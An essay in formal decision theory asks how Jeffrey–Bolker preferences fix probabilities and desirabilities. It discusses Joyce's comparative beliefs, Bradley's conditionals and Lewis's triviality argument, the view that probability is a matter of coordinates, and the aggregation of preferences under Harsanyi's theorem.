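A behaviourist will ask how anyone could observe this ranking. If we cannot infer from the agent's choices whether she thinks good weather more likely than bad, we cannot use them to confirm the judgement that fixed c at 1/6 either. Joyce replies that the demand for behavioural evidence rests on outdated assumptions: that psychology should deal only with observable quantities, that we can analyse preference as behaviour, and that beliefs are rational or irrational only because of their role in producing action. He rejects all three but does not argue against them at length.

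Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, separates two claims that behaviourists make. He finds it defensible that the evidence for what people think and want must come from observed behaviour. He finds it much less plausible that behaviour explains the properties of preference, since preferences explain behaviour. He also notes that someone can prefer that her grandchildren have happy lives, though she will never be able to choose this. Bolker's theorem relies on many such preferences, including those about the weather. A behaviourist who rejects a belief ranking because it can't be observed in choices should therefore reject most of the preference ranking too.

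Ramsey's doubts about introspecting numerical degrees of belief count less against Joyce's proposal than one might expect. A judgement that good weather is more probable than bad involves no numbers. It is also easier to make than many of the preferences Bolker needs, such as one between "neutral or good weather" and "good weather, or bad weather with two heads".

The behaviourist is still right that people can misreport their beliefs. Joyce's axioms provide a partial check, because they can reveal a conflict between an agent's stated beliefs and her preferences. But they cannot reveal the error if she says good and bad weather are equally probable when she really thinks bad weather is somewhat more likely, because both beliefs are compatible with her preferences.

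### Deriving probability from preference

Others complain that Joyce assumes what decision theory was supposed to prove. Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage hoped to show that anyone with rational preferences must have beliefs that obey the laws of probability. If we start with axioms about belief, we can no longer justify those laws by appealing to preferences.

Joyce accepts this consequence. The incoherent weather agent shows that Bolker's axioms cannot supply the justification when preferences are bounded. He thinks the theories that claim to supply it rely on preferences that nobody is required to have. Even if Savage's assumptions about preference were acceptable, Joyce would not switch to Savage's theory, because its formula is not partition invariant and can give wrong results when the outcomes omit something the agent cares about.

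Savage's derivation also depends on an assumption about belief. As *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* points out, his theorem establishes that exactly one probability function represents the agent's preferences in the way he describes, but not that this function represents her confidence in anything. Savage made the connection by defining "more likely" in terms of bets. If confidence is a real psychological state, his definition becomes a substantive claim about how confidence and preference are related, and it plays the same role in his theory as the linking conditions do in Joyce's.

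Bradley likewise observes that a critic could accept every axiom of preference and still deny that the resulting P measures belief. He agrees that preferences are evidence of what people believe, but he does not think the laws of rational preference explain the laws of rational belief.

Even so, Joyce assumes more about belief than a linking condition. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* notes that his axioms for the belief ranking determine P without reference to the agent's preferences. It offers a theorem that places minimal conditions on belief. The theorem first constructs utilities from preferences and then uses them to measure probabilities, much as Ramsey did. It is meant to show that preferences can sometimes explain what it means to be three times as confident of one thing as of another, even if the belief ranking fits several probability functions.

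In Joyce's theorem, the belief ranking alone is enough to determine P. Preferences determine D and show whether the agent's beliefs and desires fit together. This is not a problem if the aim is to describe her attitudes, but it means Joyce must defend de Finetti's axioms as requirements on belief in their own right.

There is some evidence that people violate de Finetti's axioms. Mackenzie cites the economist Daniel Ellsberg's work on events with known and unknown chances. In Ellsberg's best-known case, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If these bets reveal their beliefs, adding yellow to both sides has reversed the comparison, which the axioms forbid. But someone who separates belief from preference can say that these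 people think red and black equally probable and dislike betting when they do not know the chances. Savage's definition of "more likely" rules out this explanation.

### Assuming probabilities outright

A simpler course is to assume both P and Jeffrey's formula from the start, as Bradley does at the beginning of his unified theory. He adopts the usual laws of probability, sets D(T) to 0, and takes Jeffrey's formula for two incompatible propositions as an axiom. Since P is given along with D, we don't have to ask whether it is unique. We also don't need an atomless algebra, so an agent can have views about three kinds of weather without having any about endless coin tosses. The calculations work as before. For example, these axioms imply that if P(A) is less than 1, the desirability of "not A" is −P(A)D(A)/[1 − P(A)]. With the original weather numbers, the absence of good weather is worth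 −0.3/0.7, or about −0.43.

This is enough if we only want to calculate with an agent's probabilities and desirabilities. But it does not explain what it means for her to give good weather a probability of 0.35, or why her degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. On Joyce's account, 0.35 represents a pattern in her comparisons. She thinks good weather is more probable than the raffle being won by one of 34 given tickets, exactly as probable as its being won by one of 35, and less probable than its being won by one of 36.

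## The view that conditional propositions fill the gap

Joyce completes Jeffrey's theory by asking the agent which propositions she finds more probable. Richard Bradley asks only about her preferences, but has her rank conditionals as well, such as "if it rains, the match is cancelled". In "A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals" (1998), he proved that a rational ranking that includes conditionals determines the agent's probabilities. He developed the theory further in "A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory".

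Savage's bets also attach a result to a condition, but someone has to offer them, whereas people already have beliefs and desires about conditionals. A football fan may think it likely that if it rains, the match is cancelled, and hope that this is false. As with Jeffrey's other propositions, preferring one conditional to another means preferring the news that the first is true to the news that the second is true.

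### How probable and how good a conditional is

Write A → B for "if A, B". With D(T) set to 0, Bradley's two formulas are

P(A → B) = P(B | A) and

D(A → B) = P(A) × [D(A and B) − D(A)].

The first formula is called Adams's Thesis, after the philosopher Ernest Adams. For example, when someone rolls a fair die, the probability is 1/3 that if the number is even, it is a six. *Conditionals and the Logic of Decision* (2000) derives both formulas informally from Jeffrey's notion of desirability and some weak constraints on preference.

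To illustrate the second, suppose the weather agent also cares about a match. If the weather is bad, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the organisers will cancel it. Bad weather has desirability −0.8 with a cancellation and −0.55 without one, which averages to −0.75, as before. "If the weather is bad, the match is cancelled" then has desirability 0.4 × (−0.8 + 0.75) = −0.02, and "if the weather is bad, the match goes ahead" has 0.4 × (−0.55 + 0.75) = 0.08. We subtract the desirability of bad weather because from either conditional she learns only what will happen if the weather is bad, not that it will be bad. We multiply by 0.4 because that is her probability of bad weather. The first conditional is only slightly bad news because she already expected a cancellation in bad weather.

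We can also join several conditionals together. If A₁, …, Aₙ are incompatible and cover everything that could happen, then "if A₁, B₁; …; if Aₙ, Bₙ" has desirability

P(A₁)D(A₁ and B₁) + … + P(Aₙ)D(Aₙ and Bₙ).

This is Savage's formula for an act, except that the value of a result can depend on the state in which it occurs. The formula for a single conditional follows from it. "If not A, not A" is trivially true, so adding it to A → B changes nothing, and the pair has the value P(A)D(A and B) + P(not A)D(not A). Since T has desirability 0, the second term equals −P(A)D(A).

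Bradley concludes that Savage's and Jeffrey's theories are compatible. Savage gives a formula for conjunctions of conditionals and Jeffrey gives one for disjunctions, and the same agent can follow both. Bradley's logic also eliminates Savage's impossible acts. In it, A → B is equivalent to A → (A and B), and a conditional with a contradictory consequent is itself contradictory unless its antecedent is too. "If it is cold, I drink lemonade on a hot day" is therefore equivalent to the contradiction F, which the agent does not rank.

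### Finding a probability from a preference between conditionals

We could not predict from the weather agent's other preferences whether she would rather bet a small prize on good weather or on bad. On this view, she ranks the two bets as the conditionals "if the weather is good, I get the prize" and "if the weather is bad, I get the prize". Changing c divides the desirability of A → B by 1 + cD(A and B), so it can change the order of two conditionals, but never that of two plain propositions. If the prize is worth 0.25 on her original numbers and she prefers it in bad weather, c must be greater than about −0.15.

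An indifference can fix c exactly. Take a fair coin that she does not care about, and ask her to compare these prospects:

- if the coin lands heads, the weather is good, and if it lands tails, the weather is bad;
- if the coin lands heads, the weather is neutral, and if it lands tails, the weather is neutral.

The first is worth half of D(good) plus half of D(bad), and the second is worth 0. If she is indifferent between them, D(good) and D(bad) must be equally far from 0, which happens only when c is 1/6 and good and bad weather each have probability 0.35. Joyce's agent arrived at the same numbers by judging directly that good and bad weather were equally probable.

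### The axioms

The theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive and that plain propositions satisfy Averaging. It adds three axioms about conditionals:

- *Preference for Conditionals*: the agent weakly prefers A → B to A → C exactly when she weakly prefers "A and B" to "A and C".
- *Independence*: if A and E are incompatible, she weakly prefers "if A, B; if E, G" to "if A, C; if E, G" exactly when she weakly prefers A → B to A → C.
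- *Averaging Conditionals*: "if A, then B if E and C if not E" ranks between "if A, then E and B" and "if A, then C and not E".

Further axioms guarantee plenty of propositions like the coin toss, which the agent does not care about and considers as likely true as false. These propositions make Bolker's Impartiality unnecessary, so it is not among the axioms. Like Ramsey, Bradley uses them to compare desirabilities, but he also uses them to add desirabilities together. A prospect Z counts as the sum of X and Y if "Z if heads, and nothing new if tails" is exactly as good as "X if heads, Y if tails". Otto Hölder's theorem about quantities that can be ordered and added then supplies the desirabilities, which are unique except for their unit.

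The probability of A is D(A → B) divided by D(A and B) − D(A). In the match example, this gives bad weather a probability of −0.02/−0.05 = 0.4. To prove that these numbers obey the laws of probability, Bradley assumes, as he did for Ramsey's method, that suitable extra details can always make one proposition exactly as good as another. Here he calls this assumption a technical aid, not a requirement of rationality.

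One of the axioms makes the strong assumption that every two prospects have a sum and that every prospect has an opposite that cancels it out. If an agent ranks anything above T, she must then also rank something twice as good, something four times as good, and so on without end, and likewise for bad prospects. Joined conditionals only average the desirabilities of plain propositions, so those desirabilities would have to be unbounded too, and unbounded preferences that satisfy Bolker's axioms fix P without any conditionals. Bradley notes that one could restrict the axiom to prospects within certain bounds, though this makes the mathematics harder. The weather agent needs the restricted version because her desirabilities are bounded. The coin example works for her with either version, since it relies only on the formulas.

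### Lewis's triviality argument

In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis showed that Adams's Thesis leads to absurd results if conditionals are ordinary propositions. Let A be "the number is even" and B "the number is a six". An ordinary proposition A → B would satisfy

P(A → B) = P(A → B | B)P(B) + P(A → B | not B)P(not B).

Suppose that Adams's Thesis holds for the agent's probabilities now and would still hold if she learned B or learned "not B". After learning B, she is certain of a six given an even number, so P(A → B | B) is 1. After learning "not B", she is certain that there is no six, so P(A → B | not B) is 0. By the law of total probability, P(A → B) is then equal to P(B), which is 1/6. But according to Adams's Thesis, it is P(B | A), which is 1/3.

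The same reasoning yields P(B | A) = P(B) whenever "A and B" and "A and not B" both have positive probability. This equality can hold for all such A and B only if the agent never gives positive probability to three incompatible propositions. She could give positive probability to both results of a coin toss, but to at most two results of a die roll. *Indicative conditionals* extends the result to a much wider class of conditionals.

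Bradley, in *Multidimensional Possible-world Semantics for Conditionals*, gets a similar result from a weaker assumption, that someone who is certain the number is not a six but thinks it may be even should give no credence to "if it is even, it is a six". Suppose this conditional is a set of possible worlds. Unless it entails that the number is a six, the set includes some world where the number is not a six. Someone could then be certain that the number is not a six while giving positive probability to that world and to the number being even. She would have to give the conditional positive probability, which contradicts the assumption.

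Lewis concluded that Adams's Thesis is false. He took "if A, B" to mean "not A, or B", which logicians call the material conditional. He used the conventions of conversation to explain why we are reluctant to assert some probable conditionals. On this reading, "if the number is even, it is a six" has probability 2/3, since it is true whenever the number is odd. Bradley objects that this reading makes "if I try to climb Everest, I will succeed" very probable for someone who will never try, yet even "it is probable that if I try, I will succeed" sounds wrong.

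The material conditional does not help with uniqueness, because "not A, or B" is already in Jeffrey's algebra. It also causes trouble for plans, as Huttegger and Rothfus (2021) explain in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*. Suppose a manager considers high and low demand equally likely. She will find out which it is, and then either expand production or leave it unchanged.

| Case | Probability | Desirability |
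|---|---|---|
| High demand, expand | 0.1 | 10 |
| High demand, leave alone | 0.4 | 9 |
| Low demand, leave alone | 0.4 | 1 |
| Low demand, expand | 0.1 | 0 |

She does better to expand production if demand is high and leave it alone if demand is low. If plans consist of material conditionals, this sensible plan is the disjunction of the first and third cases and is worth (1 + 0.4)/0.5 = 2.8. The opposite plan is worth (3.6 + 0)/0.5 = 7.2, because its truth would be a sign of high demand. She would therefore adopt the opposite plan and abandon it as soon as she learned the level of demand. On Bradley's formula, the sensible plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and the opposite one 4.5. Huttegger and Rothfus prove that if the conditionals in an agent's plans obey Preference for Conditionals and an additivity rule, an agent who follows the most desirable plan will never have reason to abandon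 it. Bradley adopts both conditions in his 2017 book.

Other philosophers, including Dorothy Edgington and Allan Gibbard, keep Adams's Thesis and deny that conditionals state facts. Bradley replies that we argue about conditionals much as we argue about facts, and that we use them to infer facts. It is hard to see how a conditional that is neither true nor false could let us infer "the match is cancelled" from "it is raining".

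### What the enlarged domain contains

In "A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory", Bradley also keeps Adams's Thesis and rejects the assumption that conditionals obey the same logic as other propositions. The plain propositions form a Boolean algebra, and so do the conditionals that share any given antecedent, but the whole domain need not. The function P covers only plain propositions and simple conditionals. It gives no probability to "the number is a six, and if it is even, it is a six", so Lewis cannot divide the conditional into a part with a six and a part without one. The disadvantage is that the agent has preferences between joined conditionals to which the theory assigns no probability.

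His later work takes a different approach and restores classical logic. We can be uncertain about which world is actual, and also about which world would be the case under some supposition. Bradley calls the second kind of thing a counter-fact. For the die and the supposition that the number is even, the possibilities are:

| Actual number | Number supposing it is even | Probability |
|---|---|---|
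| Six | Six | 1/6 |
| Two or four | Two or four | 1/3 |
| Odd | Six | 1/6 |
| Odd | Two or four | 1/3 |

If the number really is even, supposing that it is even changes nothing, so no row pairs an actual six with a supposed two or four. "If the number is even, it is a six" is true in the first and third rows, so its probability is 1/3, as Adams's Thesis requires. The probabilities in the last two rows depend on a further assumption, that what would be the case supposing A is independent of whether A is true. Bradley defends this assumption for indicative conditionals, where we suppose that something is true as a matter of fact. Conditionals such as "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" involve a different kind of supposition.

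The full domain needs a counter-fact for every supposition. With three worlds, there are seven suppositions, one for each non-empty set of worlds. There are then 72 ways to combine an actual world with a counter-fact for each supposition, or six if the counter-fact for any true supposition must be the actual world. Propositions, including conditionals, are sets of these combinations.

Lewis's argument fails at the step that sets P(A → B | not B) to 0. If the agent learns that the number is not a six and simply deletes the first row, the third row has a fifth of the remaining probability. P(A → B | not B) is therefore 1/5, and Lewis's equation gives 1/6 + 1/5 × 5/6 = 1/3, the right answer. But once she knows there is no six, Adams's Thesis requires her to give the conditional probability 0, so she has to delete the third row as well. The thesis can hold only if learning a fact can change her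 opinion about counter-facts in ways that ordinary conditioning would not.

### Coins and the weather again

Jeffrey wanted to avoid gambles in which a coin toss determines the weather, because they conflict with the agent's beliefs about causes. The coin example above seems to rely on such a gamble, and Bradley's axioms require combinations like it for prospects of every kind.

Bradley responds by including these combinations as prospects without assuming that anyone can choose them. "If the coin lands heads, the weather is good" might be true by coincidence. The weather agent thinks the coin and the weather are unrelated, so she gives this conditional the same probability as good weather. She can say how welcome it would be without believing that coins control the weather. Unlike Ramsey's agent, she does not have to imagine a reliable offer.

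I think this meets Jeffrey's objection about causes, but the formula for joined conditionals also assumes that the value of each result doesn't depend on what would otherwise have happened. The formula therefore ignores regret. When the coin lands tails and the weather is bad, the agent may mind this more if she knows that heads would have come with good weather. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Counterfactual Desirability*, hold that what could have been often does affect the desirability of what happens. They extend Jeffrey's theory to allow for this and use the extended theory to account for Allais's preferences.

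If we allow regrets, the coin example no longer fixes c. We inferred that c is 1/6 because the agent was indifferent between the coin prospect and neutral weather. But we could also keep her original numbers, on which good and bad weather average 0.125, and say that regret makes the coin prospect worse than this by 0.125. By adjusting the desirabilities of all the other conditionals in the same way, we can reproduce her entire ranking. Karni similarly objects to Savage that the probabilities are unique only given an assumption about value that the agent's preferences cannot test. Richard Bradley assumes less than Savage, since he lets the value of a result depend on the state in which it occurs. Even so, Seamus Bradley, in *Richard Bradley, 'Decision Theory with a Human Face'*, declines to predict whether the book's conditions on belief in conditionals will survive sustained scrutiny. He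 notes that Savage's way of representing acts also looked harmless until people noticed what it required.

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Richard Bradley no longer relies on preference alone. He starts from Bolker's and Joyce's theorems, adds conditionals, and derives probabilities and desirabilities from comparative judgements of both belief and desire. Because he includes comparative beliefs, he does not need the conditionals to fix c, and he uses them mainly to represent Savage's acts and reasoning about what might happen.

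## The view that there is nothing further to settle

Joyce and Bradley both look for extra information that would fix the number c. A fourth view is that no information is missing. On this view, we can describe the weather agent equally well with any permitted value of c, because probability and value are two coordinates of a single preference. No one description is then the true one, just as neither of two grids drawn at different angles on a map is the town's real grid.

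### Two measures on an equal footing

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory online, proposed a version of this view in 2009. He starts with finitely many cases, each with a positive probability. We can always choose a utility scale on which every case has a positive utility and T has utility 1. Multiplying each case's probability by its utility then gives a second set of positive numbers that add up to 1. Nesov calls the original measure P and the new one Q, so the expected utility of A is Q(A)/P(A). Q is the value measure v on a scale chosen so that it also obeys the laws of probability.

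For the weather agent, we can get such a scale by adding 1 to her original desirabilities:

| Weather | P | Utility | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Bad | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The numbers in the last column are also her probabilities when c is 1. If T has desirability 0 on the old scale, the utilities on any scale of Nesov's kind are 1 + cD for some positive c. Q is then P(1 + cD), which is the formula for P′. So Q, which was supposed to represent value, is one of the probability functions that fit her preferences.

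Both measures also respond to new information in the same way. Suppose the agent learns that the weather will not be bad. We remove bad weather from each measure and rescale what remains, so that P gives good and neutral weather 1/2 each, and Q gives them 2/3 and 1/3. Dividing Q by P gives utilities of 4/3 and 2/3, which are the old utilities of 2 and 1 in a different unit. We therefore can't identify the measure of belief by looking for the one that changes by conditioning.

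Nesov then mixes the two measures:

p′ = αp + (1 − β)q and q′ = βq + (1 − α)p.

Nesov gives α > β as the condition for preserving the agent's preferences, but this does not fit the formula. Bolker's uniqueness theorem implies that the order stays the same when αβ − (1 − α)(1 − β), which equals α + β − 1, is positive. The condition should therefore be α + β > 1, with all the new values still positive. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, for example, Nesov's condition holds, but the new utilities of good, neutral and bad weather are about 0.58, 0.82 and 1.5, which reverses the ranking. If α and β are both 0.8, his condition fails, but the utilities are 1.5, 1 and about 0.47, in the right order. The mixing formula is sound, and so is the point he uses it to make, that nothing about P marks it as the measure of belief.

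Nesov concludes that an agent's prior, meaning her probabilities before she receives any evidence, is part of her preference. He supports this with a case like the one we used to compare Averaging with independence, in which A is better than B but "A or C" is worse than "B or C". No choice of desirabilities could produce this ranking if the agent thought A, B and C equally probable, so the ranking already reflects her probabilities. If Nesov is right, choosing a prior partly involves deciding what to value, and we should expect it to be just as hard.

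### Propositions as arrows

Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, presents the same idea as a picture, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant. We plot each proposition as a point, with its probability P on the horizontal axis and its value v on the vertical axis, and draw an arrow to it from the origin. With the original numbers, good weather is at (0.3, 0.3), neutral weather at (0.3, 0) and bad weather at (0.4, −0.3). The impossible proposition F is at the origin.

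To find the arrow for the disjunction of two incompatible propositions, we place their arrows end to end. "Good or neutral weather" is at (0.6, 0.3). Desirability is v/P, which is the slope of the arrow, so the agent prefers A to B if A's arrow is further anticlockwise than B's. Averaging is easy to see here, because the sum of two arrows always points in a direction between them.

A different pair of P and v corresponds to a different choice of axes. The arrows stay where they are, but their coordinates change. We may stretch or tilt the axes but not reflect them, since a reflection would swap clockwise and anticlockwise and so reverse the preferences. Demski calls a change of axes that alters the probabilities a "Jeffrey–Bolker rotation".

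Probabilities must be positive, so we need a straight line through the origin with every arrow strictly on one side. A proposition's probability is proportional to the distance from the tip of its arrow to this line. For the weather agent, the line can tilt one way until it meets the arrow for good weather and the other way until it meets the arrow for bad weather, which gives the familiar limits of −1 and 4/3 for c. If desirabilities are unbounded in both directions, there are arrows as close as we like to straight up and to straight down. Only the vertical line has all of them on one side, so the probabilities are unique.

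The picture also helps to show what a supporter of this view can count as fact. Two equally desirable propositions have arrows in the same direction, and the ratio of their lengths is the same on any axes. For arrows in different directions, the ratio of lengths depends on the axes, but we can compare areas. The parallelogram with the arrows for A and B as its sides has an area of

P(A) × P(B) × [D(A) − D(B)],

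if A is the better of the two. Every permitted change of axes multiplies all such areas by the same number. For good and bad weather, the area is 0.3 × 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.21 on the original numbers, and with c at 0.5 it is 0.45 × 0.25 × 1.87, which is again 0.21. So there is a fact about how large this product is compared with the product for another pair of propositions, but no fact about how much of it comes from probability and how much from desirability.

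Garrabrant would allow some arrows that Bolker's axioms exclude. He requires only that F be the sole proposition at the origin, so another proposition could be at (0, 0.1), for example, with zero probability and infinite desirability. Its arrow points straight up, so the agent can still rank it. If c is 0.5, the same arrow has a probability of 0.05 and a desirability of 2. On the view that there is nothing further to settle, it makes no difference whether we say that the agent gives an infinitely good prospect no chance or a fairly good one a 5% chance.

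### Two paths and two worlds

Demski illustrates the change of axes with a traveller who can take a left or a right path and does not know which of two worlds she is in. In L-world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In R-world, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She considers all four combinations equally probable. Demski rotates the axes by 30 degrees, but we can see the same effect by setting c to 0.5, which keeps the total probability at 1:

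| Path and world | P, c = 0 | D, c = 0 | P, c = 0.5 | D, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, L-world | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Right, L-world | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right, R-world | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Left, R-world | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |

Originally, the traveller's path was no evidence about which world she was in. With c at 0.5, going left becomes evidence for L-world, because the probability of L-world is 0.375/0.5625 = 2/3 if she goes left but only 0.125/0.4375 = 2/7 if she goes right.

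She still prefers the left path. Its desirability has fallen from 0.25 to 0.22, and that of the right path from −0.25 to −0.29. Going right is now a sign that she is in R-world, where the right path is better, and this counts in its favour. However, the difference between the paths has grown from 2 to 2.67 in L-world, but only from 1 to 1.07 in R-world. Demski suggests that the higher stakes in L-world roughly make up for the new correlation, but admits that he has no good intuitive account of what such an agent is thinking.

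The path and the world are independent only if c is 0. A supporter of the view must therefore deny that there is any fact about whether the traveller regards her choice as evidence about her surroundings. Demski finds the correlation odd but accepts it as a consequence of the axioms. He thinks the picture makes it more natural to interpret an agent's probability for a world as a measure of how much she cares about what happens there, rather than as an estimate of anything objective.

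### Risk-neutral probabilities

Finance has a well-known example of probabilities with values mixed into them. Suppose an investor thinks a boom and a slump equally likely. An extra dollar is worth 0.8 to her in a boom and 1.2 in a slump, when she would be poorer. Multiplying each probability by the worth of a dollar gives 0.4 for the boom and 0.6 for the slump. Economists call these her risk-neutral probabilities. (If the products did not add to 1, we would rescale them.) If we ignore interest, she will pay up to 60 cents for a promise of one dollar in a slump. So will someone who thinks a slump 60% likely and values a dollar equally in both cases.

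Traders use such probabilities to price assets every day. In *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (2025), the decision theorist Robert Nau explains why they are so useful. If a market offers no riskless profit, a single set of risk-neutral probabilities accounts for its prices, and all the traders share it because they have adjusted their investments to those prices. These probabilities need not match what any trader believes. Nau holds that we cannot uniquely separate a trader's beliefs from the value she places on money in different circumstances, and that this is not necessarily a problem. He had gone further in *De Finetti was Right* (2001), arguing that there is no numerical measure of pure belief, only the rates at which people will bet money.

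The comparison shows that we can explain much behaviour without separating belief from value. But risk-neutral probabilities describe only small bets made from the investor's present position, whereas a Jeffrey–Bolker pair describes her whole ranking of propositions. And to explain the 0.6, we said that the investor considered a slump 50% likely, which is a claim about her beliefs alone.

Nau's emphasis on betting also fits poorly with Jeffrey's theory, since many of the preferences in that theory concern things the agent could not choose. In *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) argues that we need such preferences to identify beliefs whenever the value of a prize depends on the state.

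### What people report

Investors also report their expectations in surveys. The economist John Cochrane has conjectured that they report risk-neutral expectations, since these are all they need for making decisions. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) tested this conjecture in *Do survey expectations of stock returns reflect risk adjustments?* An investor who can trade freely will move money between shares and safe bonds until neither looks better to her at the margin. The return she expects from shares, calculated with her risk-neutral probabilities, must then equal the interest rate on safe bonds, whatever she believes and however much she dislikes risk.

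The survey answers did not fit. In surveys going back to the 1980s, individual investors, professional investors, economists and chief financial officers expected shares to return 1 to 5 percentage points more than the safe rate. Random errors in the answers cannot explain the gap, because among individual investors and financial officers it was predictably larger when share prices were high relative to dividends. Adam and colleagues also looked for a milder tendency to give bad outcomes too much weight. They found that forecasts were about right on average, though too optimistic at some times and too pessimistic at others.

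The study rules out one way of mixing values into reported beliefs, but it could not rule out every way, since weights that vary arbitrarily over time could fit any set of answers. There is also some evidence that values affect reports on other subjects, as people seem to overestimate the chance of very bad events such as dying or becoming a victim of crime. Still, when these investors said what they expected from shares, they were not simply restating the probabilities implied by their trades. Someone who thinks that only behaviour matters could count a survey answer as behaviour, but they would then be conceding that there is evidence about belief besides preferences.

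### Evidence and accuracy

Evidence also constrains beliefs in a way that it does not constrain desires. Suppose someone knows that a coin is fair, and that heads is worth 1 to her and tails −1. Setting c to 0.5 changes her probability for heads to 0.75, and the values of heads and tails to 0.67 and −2. These numbers fit her preferences just as well. But if she really were 75% confident that a fair coin would land the way she hoped, we would accuse her of wishful thinking.

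Her confidence would also make her less accurate. A standard way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the forecast probability and 1 if the event happens, or 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Over many tosses of a fair coin, a probability of 0.5 for heads always scores 0.25, while a probability of 0.75 scores 0.3125 on average. No record of tosses could show in the same way that she is wrong to give tails a desirability of −2.

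A supporter could reply that "this coin is fair" is itself a belief, and that we have described it using one choice of axes. But the bettor's preferences fix the probability of heads at 0.5 for any fair toss in which she has no stake. If she thinks the toss she has bet on is no more likely to land heads than the others, c must be 0. Her judgement rests on the principle that wanting something to be true is no evidence that it is. Anyone who holds that c is a matter of convention has to say that a person can neither follow this principle nor violate it.

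Nesov has since limited his claim to agents whose way of making decisions is already given, which partly meets this objection. He thinks someone who starts with only a world to live in and a vague idea of how to act would have more reason to treat probability as a separate matter. But most people who want to know what to believe are in this second position.

### Rival representations with the same rule

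Philosophers had already discussed whether probabilities are an artefact of how we choose to represent preferences. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Lyle Zynda pointed out that we can describe anyone who maximises expected utility as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, we can replace each probability p with 9p + 1, so that 0.3 becomes 3.7 and T gets 10. These new numbers are not additive. We also have to change how we combine belief with utility. If we multiply each utility u by its new degree of belief and subtract u, we get (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, which gives the same ranking as before.

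In Jeffrey's theory, every rival P obeys the laws of probability, and every rival D combines with its P according to Jeffrey's own formula. So one cannot rule out the rivals by requiring, as one could in reply to Zynda, that degrees of belief obey those laws or combine with utility in the usual way.

Another answer to Zynda is that 9p + 1 is just another notation for the same beliefs. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends this by comparing degrees of belief with lengths. We normally measure lengths so that they add up when we lay objects end to end, but we could use a scale on which they multiply without changing how long the objects are. Such a change of notation alters each quantity by a fixed rule that depends only on its old value. Zynda's change passes this test, because any two propositions with the same probability also have the same value of 9p + 1. Karni's shifting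 of belief into utilities that vary with the state fails it, because it turns a single utility into different utilities in different states.

The test was designed for theories like Savage's, but if we apply it to Jeffrey's, the rival probabilities fail it too. The original probabilities of good and neutral weather are both 0.3, but when c is 0.5 they are 0.45 and 0.3. The rivals therefore describe different states of mind if beliefs and desires are separate causes of preference, as *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* assumes. Someone who thinks that preferences come first will not accept this assumption, and will regard all the descriptions as equivalent.

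If belief and desire are separate causes, one can change while the other stays the same. Suppose the weather agent loses her taste for sunshine and finds good weather no better than neutral, while her probabilities and her dislike of bad weather stay the same. On her original numbers, she should be indifferent between "good or bad weather" and "neutral or bad weather", since each is worth −0.3/0.7, or about −0.43. On the numbers with c at 0.5, she should prefer "good or bad weather", which is still worth about −0.43, to "neutral or bad weather", which is worth −0.3/0.55, or about −0.55. The two descriptions therefore imply different preferences after the change, although they fit the same preferences before it.

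If she turns out to be indifferent, a supporter of the view can still describe her before the change with c at 0.5. But to fit her new preferences, good and neutral weather must then be equally probable, whereas before the change their probabilities were 0.45 and 0.3. On this description, she changed her opinion about tomorrow's weather just because she stopped enjoying the sun. The theory allows this, but the original description explains her new preferences solely by the fact that she stopped enjoying the sun.

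## What happens when several people's preferences are combined

If choosing among the many pairs of P and D is only a choice of coordinates, it should make no difference when we use the numbers, for example to combine several people's preferences into a group preference. Economists and utilitarian philosophers often do this by adding utilities, but the utilities in Jeffrey's theory change with c.

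### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to show that a reasonable society has to add people's utilities. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that society's preferences over the same prospects do too. Suppose also that society's preferences meet the Pareto condition: if everyone finds A at least as good as B, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers A, society strictly prefers it. Then we can choose a utility function for each person and one for society so that social utility is the sum of individual utilities.

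The theorem leaves open how much each person counts. Preferences do not fix the unit of anyone's utility, so we could double one person's numbers and get a different sum that respects unanimity just as well. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2008), in *Preference Aggregation after Harsanyi*, suggest starting from a social ranking that people accept as even-handed and inferring how they have implicitly compared one person's gains with another's losses.

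Harsanyi's agents rank lotteries with stated probabilities, so they can disagree only about values. If people form their own probabilities, as in Savage's theory, the usual proofs first establish that society and all its members agree on the probability of every event. Broome points out how restrictive this is. People rarely agree about every probability, so a social preference can rarely both be coherent and respect unanimity. Theories that allow for vaguer beliefs have a similar problem. For one such theory, *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a planner can give everyone positive weight only if at least one probability function is among those that every individual considers most plausible.

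### What carries over to Jeffrey's theory

Broome asked whether Harsanyi's theorem holds for preferences that satisfy Bolker's axioms. He gives T desirability 0 for everyone. Call a proposition neutral for someone if she finds it as good as T. Broome also assumes that for each person, some proposition is neutral for everyone else but not for her. Then, if society is coherent and respects unanimity, its value measure is a weighted sum of the individual value measures, with positive weights.

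To see why, take any proposition A. For each person, we find a proposition that offsets A for her and is neutral for everyone else. The disjunction of A and all these offsets is neutral for everyone, so it must be neutral for society. The social value of A is therefore minus the total social value of the offsets. Each offset matters to only one person, and its social value is a fixed multiple of its value to her, so the social value of A is a weighted sum of its values to the individuals.

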